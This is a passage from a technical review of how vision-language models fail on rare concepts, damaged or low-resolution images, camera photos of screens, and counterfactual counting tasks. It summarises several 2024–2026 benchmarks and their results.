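Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This may be because common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training set. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and examined models trained on the rest. These models were much less accurate overall, but accuracy still rose with a concept's frequency. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, though the gap was smaller for the strongest models.

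Counting can show that a named concept is rare in a particular dataset, but it can't identify an unusual view of a common concept, and the tagger may miss the rarest things. For a closed model, counts from public datasets are only indirect evidence. Concept frequencies in four of the public sets were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), so something rare in all of them is probably rare in a private web collection too, although the developer may have bought or created extra data on that subject.

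Photos taken after a model's training cut-off offer firmer evidence for closed models. If the cut-off is accurate and the developer hasn't updated the model since, the model can't have memorised them. Their content may still be familiar, though, because a golden retriever photographed this year looks much like one photographed last year. A photo of a phone that went on sale after the cut-off is a better test, although leaks and previews may have described the phone months earlier.

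Only someone who controls the training can be sure that a concept was missing from the training data. Researchers can delete every example of the concept, train a model and test it, as in an experiment described in the next section. If they also train a second model with the examples left in, they can measure how much the missing data matter. Doing this with the largest models would be extremely expensive, and results from small models may not apply to them. If the model uses a vision encoder that someone else trained, the encoder's training data may also have included the concept.

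Editing an image tests whether a particular change makes a model fail. If a model reads a road sign correctly and then fails when someone adds fog to the same photo, the edit caused the failure. Counterfactual images, such as a dog with five legs, work in the same way. The comparison is valid even when the training data are hidden, but it doesn't show that images like the edited one were rare in those data, since foggy photos are common on the web. Edits can also leave visual traces that confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the intended change.

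### Limiting the loss from a shift

If researchers could measure how far new inputs are from the training data, they might be able to say in advance how much worse a model could get. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* gives a mathematical limit of this kind. It uses *mutual information*, the average of PMI over all pairs, to measure how closely answers depend on the inputs. A model's score is

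EMI = I(inputs; model's answers) − I(inputs; correct answers)

where I is mutual information and EMI stands for effective mutual information. The subtraction is there because some subjects, such as medicine, have a narrower range of answers than others. The loss from a shift is the EMI on the training distribution minus the EMI on the new one. When only the frequencies of images and questions change, and the right answers and the way images and questions go together stay the same,

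loss ≤ H × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text measure how far the images and questions have shifted, and each is 0 if there is no shift. H reflects how uncertain the answers can be. Δ measures the mismatch between the overall mix of the model's answers and the mix of correct answers, before and after the shift. A longer version of the formula adds terms for cases where the correct answers change, as with the recycling rules.

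The researchers tested the formula on four LLaVA models, using the 27 shifts from the first section and 34 artificial ones, such as blur, frost and typing errors. The estimated loss and the estimated limit tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the rest. But the limit can be very loose. If Δ is 0.01, the last term alone adds 2.5 to it. The limit is therefore better for ranking shifts by risk than for predicting the size of a loss.

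The formula also still requires training data, since both distances are measured from the training distribution. The researchers counted only the instruction data from the last stage of training as in distribution, and used a small benchmark that resembles those data as a stand-in. An image that is rare at that stage can be common in the much larger collection that the vision encoder learned from earlier. For a closed model, even the instruction data are secret, so users of the formula would have to guess at a suitable stand-in, and a poor guess would make the limit meaningless.

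## Recognition and reasoning on unfamiliar still images

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, deleted concepts such as "zebra" only from the data used to connect a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder had already learned to recognise zebras from labelled photos, and the language model had learned what a zebra is from text. The combined model still usually failed to name a zebra in a photo.

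### A concept missing only from the connecting data

The experiment has a small and a large version. The small one joins an image classifier to GPT-2, an early language model, and has about 210 million parameters in total. Both parts are frozen, so training on captioned COCO photos changes only a linear adapter. The large version is LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters. Its usual image encoder, CLIP, already connects pictures with words, so Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with one trained only to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

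To withhold a concept, the researchers removed every image-text pair whose text named it or whose image CLIP rated as similar to it. This removed at most 9% of the data. The concepts withheld from the small models were zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. Three LLaVA models each lacked five different concepts, fifteen in total, including violin and volcano. The test used about 100 photos per concept. A written answer counted as correct if it contained the concept's name, while a retrieval model had to pick the right name from 1,000.

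| Model | Concepts withheld | Concepts included |
|---|---|---|
| Small, writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small, picks a matching text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

Some visual information still reached the language model. LLaVA described a zebra as a black and white striped giraffe and a pizza as a large round pie with a crust. Both count as failures here, although the pizza description would be of some use to someone who sent the photo.

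An adapter could handle a concept it had never met if the two parts organised concepts in the same way. Suppose that, in the encoder's vectors, zebra equals horse plus stripes. If the same relation holds in the language model's vectors, a linear adapter that maps horse and stripes correctly will also map zebra correctly. Gideoni and colleagues prove a general version. Let v_i be the encoder's vector for concept i and w_i the language model's. A linear map that turns every v_i into the matching w_i exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers a_i,

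Σ a_i v_i = 0 implies Σ a_i w_i = 0

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether real models come close to this by collecting pictures for 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". All the text models placed the right answer among their ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while all the vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that the mismatch will persist however large models become, because pictures and text contain different information.

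That conclusion is less certain than the experiment's results. Many of the analogies involve things that photographs barely show, such as countries and currencies, so poor results on them are weak evidence about visible things such as zebras. The theorem also applies to exact relations, but the analogies in real models are approximate.

More complex adapters didn't help the small model, which detected the withheld concepts 2.0% and 2.2% of the time with two nonlinear designs. LLaVA did better than the small models. To test whether it was just guessing plausible objects, such as a toothbrush in any bathroom, Gideoni and colleagues allowed only a very short answer naming the main object. Accuracy barely changed, at 19.6%, so guessing doesn't explain LLaVA's better results, but leaked examples might. In an early run, the filter missed the spelling "tooth brush", and about 20 leftover pairs were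 enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter later cut LLaVA's accuracy by about half.

The leak also suggests that this kind of failure is easy to fix once a developer knows about it. The failure is probably rare for common objects in commercial models, whose developers train the parts together on far more data. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test joint training with the concepts withheld. Their experiment also differs from the case of a newly released phone, which would be missing from the training data of the encoder and the language model as well.

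They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders. Versions did better on four tests of simple visual failures when their encoders organised concepts in a way more similar to the language model's. This similarity had almost no relationship with scores on two tests of visual and spatial reasoning. A poor match between the encoder and the language model may therefore explain some recognition errors, but other causes must account for most reasoning errors.

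### Damaged images

Many difficult uploads are bad photos of ordinary things, a form of covariate shift. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the question asked.

In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as compression to the images of eleven benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the highest severity, after further training on a standard set of instructions.

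| Benchmark | Undamaged | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 87.3% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 81.8% | 34.1% | 33.9% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0% | 23.4% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 45.2% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.3% | 31.7% | 19.9% | 68.6% | 47.0% |

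Blur lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points on school science and by 62 on reading text. A small drop can mean that the damaged image still contains enough information, that the model didn't need the image, or that its accuracy was already low. On ChartQA, for example, blur lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy only from 18.1% to 12.4%.

In some tests, damaging the images makes little difference to accuracy. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied random mixtures of 16 kinds of damage, from dirty lenses to watermarks. At full strength, the damage lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on MMMB, a general benchmark, from 80.6% to 74.5%, and Gemma3-4B's only from 71.0% to 69.1%. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested blur, noise, JPEG compression, overexposure and underexposure at three strengths each. On GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations in everyday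 photos, every score was between 55% and 61%. Accuracy was 60.1% with brightness cut to about a third and 55.3% with the strongest blur. The scores didn't fall steadily as the damage increased, probably because each condition contained different questions.

In a controlled set-up, Zhu and colleagues replaced each model's encoder and adapter with new ones, so their scores don't describe the original models. With the new parts, the models could hardly read text, scoring about 10% on TextVQA, so the set-up is suitable for studying damaged images of scenes but not of documents.

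Their main purpose was to test an obvious repair, a module that restores the encoder's vectors to what they would have been for a clean image. With the adapter unchanged, the module's effect varied between models and tasks, and it often lowered scores. Retraining the adapter on the restored vectors raised the score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. But restoring the vectors and retraining the adapter beat retraining alone in only 10 of the 36. Restored vectors help little if the adapter can't use them, and an adapter trained on damaged images may not need them. The gains were also small. On GQA, one model's score rose from 58.8% to 59.7%, and more than half of that gain came from extra training on clean images.

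As a different remedy, Parikh and colleagues corrupted some of the patch vectors during training and made the model recover the originals. This improved scores on every benchmark and type of damage they reported, but the gain on blurred text was only about two points, compared with a loss of 48 to 62 points from the blurring.

### Resolution

Shrinking a picture removes detail in a more controlled way than blur. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, took 1,200 questions with high-resolution images and reduced each image to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. They first discarded questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. They then tested eight models and fitted a straight line to the accuracy on each type of task. With x as the number of pixels on the longer side, the lines for general scene recognition and for reading text are

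scene accuracy ≈ 0.7214 + 0.000017x

text accuracy ≈ 0.2610 + 0.000372x

Going from the smallest image size to the largest added about 2 points for scenes and 46 for text. Accuracy on text was very poor until the letters became legible, then rose quickly and leveled off. Reasoning and mathematics improved only slightly with resolution and fluctuated from one size to the next.

Li and colleagues measure instability by adding up the absolute changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

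ACE = Σ |accuracy at size i+1 − accuracy at size i|

This measure counts steady improvement as instability. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst value, 0.299, but 0.237 of that is its overall gain in accuracy, from 36.2% to 59.9%, as the picture gets sharper. The remaining 0.062 comes from accuracy dropping at some image sizes and then recovering. The same subtraction leaves 0.013 for GPT-4o, so Qwen2.5-VL is still less steady.

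Enlarging a small image with software recovers only part of the accuracy lost at low resolution. For 224-pixel images, a program that fills in plausible detail raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.8%, while images originally at 448 pixels gave 53.2%. Adding a blank border to the 448-pixel images raised accuracy to as much as 55.3%, even though the border added no information. The number of patches therefore seems to affect the model separately from what the patches show. All of these models are old by late 2026, so the difference between scenes and text will probably outlast the scores.

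### Answering less often

A damaged image can also change whether a model answers. *PhoneQC* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used photos that people had uploaded to sell their phones. The model had to either fill in an inspection form with the phone's model, storage, battery and defects, or pass the order to a person. On 80 orders with added blur, Qwen2.5-VL-3B filled in the form for 35%, and a version fine-tuned on such forms did so for all of them. On the forms they filled in, the two models averaged 23.3 and 25.9 out of 100, respectively.

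The fine-tuned model answered every order, but that doesn't show it was robust to the blur. On the full set of 335 orders, an empty form scores 21.2, and a form that always gives the most common answers, without using the photos, scores 28.1. These baseline scores may differ somewhat on the subset of 80, but the fine-tuned model was probably filling in forms for orders that it couldn't read. For a seller waiting for a quote, the untuned model's habit of passing most blurred orders to a person may be better. Deng and colleagues give no result for the same 80 orders without damage, so the effect of the blur itself is uncertain.

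### Photos from blind users and head-worn cameras

Artificially damaged images usually start as well-composed photos, but Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, used photos that were poor to begin with. They annotated 1,859 photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of household products, and asked four models to identify the products. The best model, GPT-4.1, was correct for 98% of the photos without quality problems and 75% of those with blur, bad framing, rotation or other flaws. It was correct for 69% of the photos with several flaws.

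Garg and colleagues show flawed images of products that sighted people could recognise, including a tube of cortisone cream that none of the four models fully identified. Curved can labels and nutrition facts panels also lowered accuracy. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision users, the most common error was missing information, such as a brand or an ingredient. For example, the caption "a box of cake mix" is correct but omits the ingredients, which someone with an allergy needs to know.

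These users can't easily check a photo before they send it. Many said that taking a good picture was the hardest part, even with apps that give guidance. Flawed photos are therefore not rare for this group, and a test with only clean product images would miss most of the difficulty. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Smart glasses create similar problems because the wearer doesn't frame each shot. *SUPERGLASSES* (2026) has 2,422 image-question pairs from three commercial smart-glasses devices, and *CRAG-MM* (2025) has about 6,200 images from glasses. *CRAG-MM* set a target for 15% of these images to be dark, blurred, cut off, partly blocked or rotated, so the figure doesn't estimate how often wearers take such photos.

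In the most recent study, *GlassGround* (November 2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues displayed screenshots from 102 apps on real phones and photographed them with four head-worn devices in four kinds of light, from a dark room to direct sun. The model received an instruction and had to point to the right button or other screen element. The screen, instruction and target stayed the same across photographs, so any difference in accuracy comes from the photograph.

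| Model | Screenshot | Shrunk | Shrunk and tilted | Camera photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.8% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 58.4% |
| Average of ten open models | 94.8% | 85.4% | 77.7% | 48.5% |

The middle columns are for edited screenshots that imitate the small size of the phone in the photo, then also its angle and background. These changes explain a little over a third of the loss for the open models, but less than a tenth for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from effects that the edits don't reproduce, such as glare, blur and the way a camera records a lit display.

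Wang and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna for their speed, and the scores of the strongest models of late 2026 might drop less. The cameras were worn by staff, not by users trying to get something done. Still, the result shows that a 97% score on screenshots doesn't mean a current model can guide someone looking at the same screen through smart glasses.

### Misreadings inside a chain of reasoning

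A model that misreads an image can still reason correctly from the misreading. Suppose a student photographs the equation 2x² = 72, whose positive solution is 6, and the model misses the small exponent. It reads 2x = 72, divides both sides by 2 and answers x = 36. Substituting 36 back into the equation seems to confirm the answer, because the model checks it against its own transcription.

For a question that needs reading and then reasoning, overall accuracy is

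P(correct) = P(read right) × P(correct | read right) + P(read wrong) × P(correct | read wrong)

The last term is usually small, since a model that misreads the image gets the right answer mainly by luck. Reading errors also accumulate. If a question about a chart needs six values and the model reads each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all six correctly only 83% of the time. Even with perfect arithmetic, its accuracy on such questions can't be much higher than that. More reasoning helps with the second factor in the formula, but it helps with the first only if it leads the model to correct a misreading.

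Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the damage in an image and its severity, describe what the damage obscures, work out what the clean image would show, and then answer. The first stage of training used examples written by GPT-4o. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward depended on identifying the damage correctly and on reasoning at a suitable length, with longer reasoning for worse images.

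On R-Bench, a benchmark of images with realistic damage, the overall score rose from 0.485 to 0.502. The largest difference was on multiple-choice questions about badly damaged images, where the original model scored 0.573 and the full method scored 0.610. A version trained without the reasoning about damage scored 0.476. All three versions scored between 0.486 and 0.498 on short open-ended questions about equally damaged images.

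Tang and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that their model loses much less accuracy than others as damage increases. From clean images to full damage, the original and trained models both lost 6.1 points on MMMB, and the trained model lost more on MMStar (7.3 points against 6.1). The trained model was slightly more accurate throughout, but it wasn't clearly more resistant to damage. This kind of reasoning also has limits. The model can infer that a blurred red octagon is a stop sign, because the shape and colour survive and stop signs look alike, but it can't infer the total on a blurred receipt.

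Longer reasoning can also lead to more errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that as answers grew longer, models paid less attention to the image, relied more on their priors, and described more things that weren't there. One plausible reason is that the image supplies a fixed number of vectors, while the model's own text keeps growing and may repeat an early mistake many times. This fits the mixed results of step-by-step prompting on OODBench. Those experiments used older models, and developers have since worked extensively on visual reasoning, so the results show that the risk exists but not how large it is now.

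Unlike longer reasoning, a second look at an image can give a model new information. Wang and colleagues cropped and enlarged the area around a model's first guess and asked the model to point again. Accuracy on camera photos rose from 70.3% to 76.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 58.4% to 61.3% for GPT-6 Luna and from 48.5% to 59.4% for the open models. Straightening the image of the phone's screen raised the open models' accuracy by about 15 percentage points but lowered GPT-6 Luna's by 11.

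### Changed rules and changed appearances

The way a developer trains a model may also affect whether it copes with an unfamiliar task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own attempts and receives a reward when they succeed. Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning.

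In one task, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their values to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. One test changed this rule in the prompt, so that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Another changed the cards' appearance, using red suits after the model had trained on black ones. The other task was to follow directions through street photographs. Its rule change replaced compass directions with left and right, and its appearance change replaced photographs of New York with ones of other cities.

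| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, changed rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, changed colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Street directions, changed rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Street directions, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card figures measure success at the whole task, while the street figures for a changed rule measure success at individual steps. In all four tests, RL improved performance and further SFT reduced it. RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, even though the reward was for solving the problem. Some SFT was still needed first, because without it the model didn't follow the required format well enough for RL to work.

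Unlike in the recycling example, the prompt states the new rule, so this isn't concept shift in the strict sense. A model that still counts a king as 10 has failed to follow an instruction.

The title is broader than the evidence, which comes from one model and two tasks. Later results on other tasks are more mixed. SFT with written reasoning slightly raised the R-Bench score of Tang and colleagues' model, from 0.485 to 0.489, and adding RL raised it a little more. On RealWorldQA, the model did slightly better with SFT alone than with SFT and RL, on clean and damaged images alike. Wang and colleagues trained two open models on pairs of screenshots and camera photos, with the correct positions as supervision. The models' accuracy on camera photos rose by 9.4 and 12.2 points, and they also improved on devices and operating systems that weren't in the training data.

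Supervised training can still bring only narrow gains. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on spatial questions at mixed resolutions. Its score rose from 45.4% to 60.7% on the category that includes such questions, but fell by one or two points on fine detail and logic and didn't improve on reading text. These studies suggest that the variety of the examples and whether they include reasoning matter, as well as the choice between SFT and RL. They don't refute Chu and colleagues, because none of them repeats the card or street tests.

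### Average and worst-case accuracy

A model that solves one version of a problem may fail on another. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) built *DynaMath* to measure this. They wrote 501 visual mathematics questions as short programs that can change the numbers, the plotted function or the shapes in the drawing, and then calculate the new answer. They generated ten versions of each question, for a total of 5,010.

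Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise. With N questions and M versions of each, the two scores are

average accuracy = (1 / NM) Σ_i Σ_j c_ij

worst-case accuracy = (1 / N) Σ_i min_j c_ij

Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had an average accuracy of about 64% and a worst-case accuracy of about 35%.

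The gap between average accuracy (64%) and worst-case accuracy (35%) reflects how the errors are distributed. A model with an independent 64% chance on every version would get all ten right only 0.64¹⁰ ≈ 1% of the time. A model that always solved 64% of the questions and never solved the rest would have a worst-case accuracy of 64%. The observed 35% lies between the two, so the models could reliably solve some questions but were sensitive to the details of many others. Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of versions, M, because adding versions can only lower it. Even a model with an independent 99% chance on each version would get all ten right only about 90% of the time.

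The models behind those figures are long out of date, but the distinction still matters for newer results. Parikh and colleagues report results on NaturalBench, where each group contains two similar photos and two questions, and each question has a different right answer for each photo. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers both questions correctly for both photos. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another older model, did so for 31.3% of the groups.

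The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 70.3% on camera photos of phone screens, with 16 photos of each screen. It therefore found the target in all 16 photos for at most 70.3% of the tasks, and possibly much less. That share matters more than the average for someone who starts following instructions indoors and then walks out into the sun.

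## Counting when the picture contradicts what the model knows

A VLM can miscount because a picture contains more objects than it can keep track of, such as boxes on a warehouse shelf. It can also miscount because its prior knowledge overrides what the picture shows. For example, it may answer that a shoe with four easily counted stripes has three, because Adidas shoes have three.

A model that gives a wrong count may have lost track, in which case it needs to get better at counting. Or it may have recalled the usual number without counting, in which case it may already be able to count. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which happened. Models also miscount ordinary photos, as OODBench's counting scores showed, so researchers test each cause with the other removed as far as possible.

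### Many objects and no usual number

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to count up to 20 triangles, squares or circles of equal size, drawn without overlaps on a white background. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. With one kind of shape in the picture, accuracy ranged from 26% for Gemma 3 27B to 60% for Qwen2.5 72B. With three kinds, it ranged from 19% to 45%. Prior knowledge can't explain the errors, because there is no usual number of triangles. Even the best model miscounted 40% of the single-shape pictures, though Guo and colleagues call those results reliable. That model's errors were mostly small, with answers off by 4% on average.

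Seven of the eight models became less accurate when told to count the left half, then the right half, and add the two counts. This may be partly because the required answer format left no room to write down the subtotals.

Newer models have the same difficulty with larger numbers. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,600 short videos of cubes or spheres in a single colour, 100 for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and each model received ten frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 16 models, at 27.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.7%. Twenty people who saw the same frames averaged 90.8% on a sample of 104 videos, and their most common answer was right for every video. They had no time limit, so their results show that the objects can be counted, but the comparison with the models may not be on equal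 terms. The task is also harder than counting in a photo, because at least one object leaves the frame at some point in 83% of the videos, and the model has to combine several views without counting anything twice.

Counting errors come partly from large numbers of objects and partly from models repeating certain answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell roughly steadily as the count rose, from 95% at five objects to 7% at 20. But LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects, none of those with 40 and 94% of those with 50. It answered "20" for 716 videos, although only 100 of them contained 20 objects, and it never answered "40". Its five most common answers made up 80% of the total. Its high score at 20 is therefore mostly a coincidence, because 20 was an answer it often gave anyway. GPT-5.4 spread its answers much more widely, but it still answered "39" for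 at least 126 more videos than any of the four nearest numbers.

The two causes can't be separated completely. Even with plain cubes, a model that fails to count them correctly still has to give a number, and it assigns some numbers a higher probability than others. Most tests wouldn't reveal this. In the nine earlier video benchmarks that Chapus and colleagues examined, the median count was never above five, and the three most common counts covered at least 45% of the videos. A model that tends to answer two or three can do well on such a test without counting much.

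### Why captions teach little about number

Many vision encoders learned from images paired with captions. CLIP was trained to pick out an image's real caption from among others drawn at random. Suppose the image shows seven oranges in a bowl and the other captions are about dogs, beaches and cars. The word "oranges" is enough to identify the right caption, so distinguishing seven oranges from eight doesn't help. The caption probably doesn't mention the number anyway. Chapus and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP failed to match pictures with captions of the form "a photo of N objects", even for small N. They argue that models built on such encoders inherit this weakness.

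Captions probably help even less with the parts of familiar things. Hardly anyone writes that the dog in a photo has four legs, because readers assume it. But plenty of text states that dogs in general have four legs, so a model can learn the number as a fact about dogs without having to check it against a picture.

### A fourth stripe on the logo

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made small changes to images of things familiar to the models. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a fifth leg to a puma and a third leg to a chicken, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly, but their average accuracy on the main test was 17%.

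| Subject | What the model had to count or judge | Accuracy | Gave the expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Legs, with one added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles and similar features | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | Stars or stripes, with one added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi | Pieces, with one removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | Rows or columns, with one added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
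| Optical illusions | Whether, for example, two circles are equal | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | Marks in the one cell that breaks a pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The optical illusions raise the average because they use yes/no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time, and because half of them are unaltered. Without them, average accuracy is 11%. With other subjects, a model may miscount because it relies on what it expects or because there are too many objects for it to count. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that can't count 20 plain triangles would probably struggle with those too. The animals' legs are better evidence that expectations cause errors, because there are few legs to count. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time.

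Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the extra leg reaches the language model by training a probe on the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time using the vision encoder's vectors, and 89.1% of the time using those from the language model's last layer. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Veikherman's team found similarly unused evidence about colour and material.

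In this test, the probe may have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as legs, because an image editor had added the extra legs. With pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which avoid this problem, the probe was right 99.4% of the time, so the encoder can evidently represent small numbers. But the complete model scored only 65.5% on the rectangles, so it was poor at telling four from five even when prior knowledge favoured neither number.

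When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from all their images, the expected wrong answer fell from 75.7% of answers to 35.1%, and accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%. Answers that were neither right nor expected rose from 7% to 27%, so other mistakes offset nearly half of the drop in expected wrong answers.

In the second experiment, o4-mini received labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. Weakening the prior exposed a difficulty with counting. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but the model may have been guessing five, because one example had five legs and so did 68 of the 91 test animals.

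### Pairs of ordinary and altered images

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to keep difficulty with counting itself from affecting the results. It has 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary image and a counterfactual version in which the number of one part has changed, such as a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels or a hand with seven fingers. The background, lighting and viewpoint stay the same, and most of the numbers are small. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from reptiles to currency symbols. Google's image generator Nano Banana made both images in each pair. People checked every pair and had the generator redo any in which the altered part was unclear.

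Sixteen models, choosing from four possible answers with reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are majority votes among 25 people per image, all of whom had passed a trial that included altered images. A single person who wasn't expecting altered images might do somewhat worse, but the images are clearly not ambiguous.

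Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on counterfactual ones. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B reached 64.6% and 62.1% on the counterfactual images. A high score on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model is counting, because a model that always gave the canonical count without examining the part would get all of them right and every counterfactual image wrong.

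### What the wrong answers were

Alzahrani and colleagues sorted the answers to the counterfactual images into three groups:

49.5% correct + 39.1% canonical count + 11.4% other = 100%

The canonical count therefore makes up 39.1 ÷ (39.1 + 11.4) = 77% of the errors.

The 77% can be compared with the rate that random miscounting would produce. Each question has three wrong options, so evenly spread errors would match the canonical count 33% of the time. Real errors are rarely spread evenly, because miscounting by one is more likely than miscounting by three. When a bird has three legs instead of two, the options are one, two, three and four. Miscounting by one gives two or four, so about half of the errors would match the canonical count by chance. When a parrot has four legs instead of two, the options are two, three, four and five. Miscounting by one then gives three or five, so the canonical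 count should be a rare error. For most pairs, random miscounting would therefore give the canonical count in at most half of the errors.

The effect also appeared without a list of options. When the models completed a sentence with a number of their own, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the canonical count 39.3% of the time, which accounts for 74% of their errors.

The models were wrong on 8.4% of the ordinary images, where the canonical count is the right answer and so cannot be among the errors. On counterfactual images, errors other than the canonical count were only slightly more common, at 11.4%. Canonical answers therefore account for 39 of the 42 points by which accuracy fell. This comparison may understate how badly the models count, since a model that miscounts an ordinary image can still get the right answer from its prior.

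Counting ability still matters. Accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, it varied between 76% and 100% with no downward trend, as expected if the models were mostly recalling the answer. Recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two.

The models also relied more on prior knowledge when the usual count was well known, as with an insect's legs, than when it varied, as with a cottage's chimneys. They gave the canonical count for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered houses.

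### Why missing parts are harder

The models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when an edit removed parts, such as one of a cat's four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when an edit added parts, depending on how many were added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook and that the models fill them in from prior knowledge.

The difference makes sense given what each edit leaves in the image. A second tail is visible, so its patches contain evidence against the usual answer, while a missing leg leaves only ordinary grass or floor. Detecting the absence requires working out where the leg should be and checking there. Models also learn from ordinary photos that body parts are often hidden. A dog photographed from the side often shows only three legs, but "four" is still the right answer to how many it has.

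Part of the gap may come from the answer options. If a cat is shown without its tail, the choices are zero, one, two and three, and the usual count, one, is the only choice adjacent to the correct answer, zero. Any miscount by one would then look like an error caused by the model's prior knowledge.

Models can also miss added parts. Vo and colleagues' altered animals all had one extra leg, and the models they tested still gave the usual number of legs 94% of the time. Those models were older, and a fifth leg among four similar ones is less obvious than a second tail or a giraffe's extra heads.

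### Where the error arises

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out what triggers the canonical answer. The table shows the change in percentage points on counterfactual images with four options.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the subject's name in the question | 16 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
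| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Hiding the name, by asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot", made almost no difference. The model must therefore be recognising the parrot in the image and answering "two" even without its name in the question. The number itself may still come from the language model, after the vision encoder passes on something equivalent to "parrot". Words can also strengthen the effect. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

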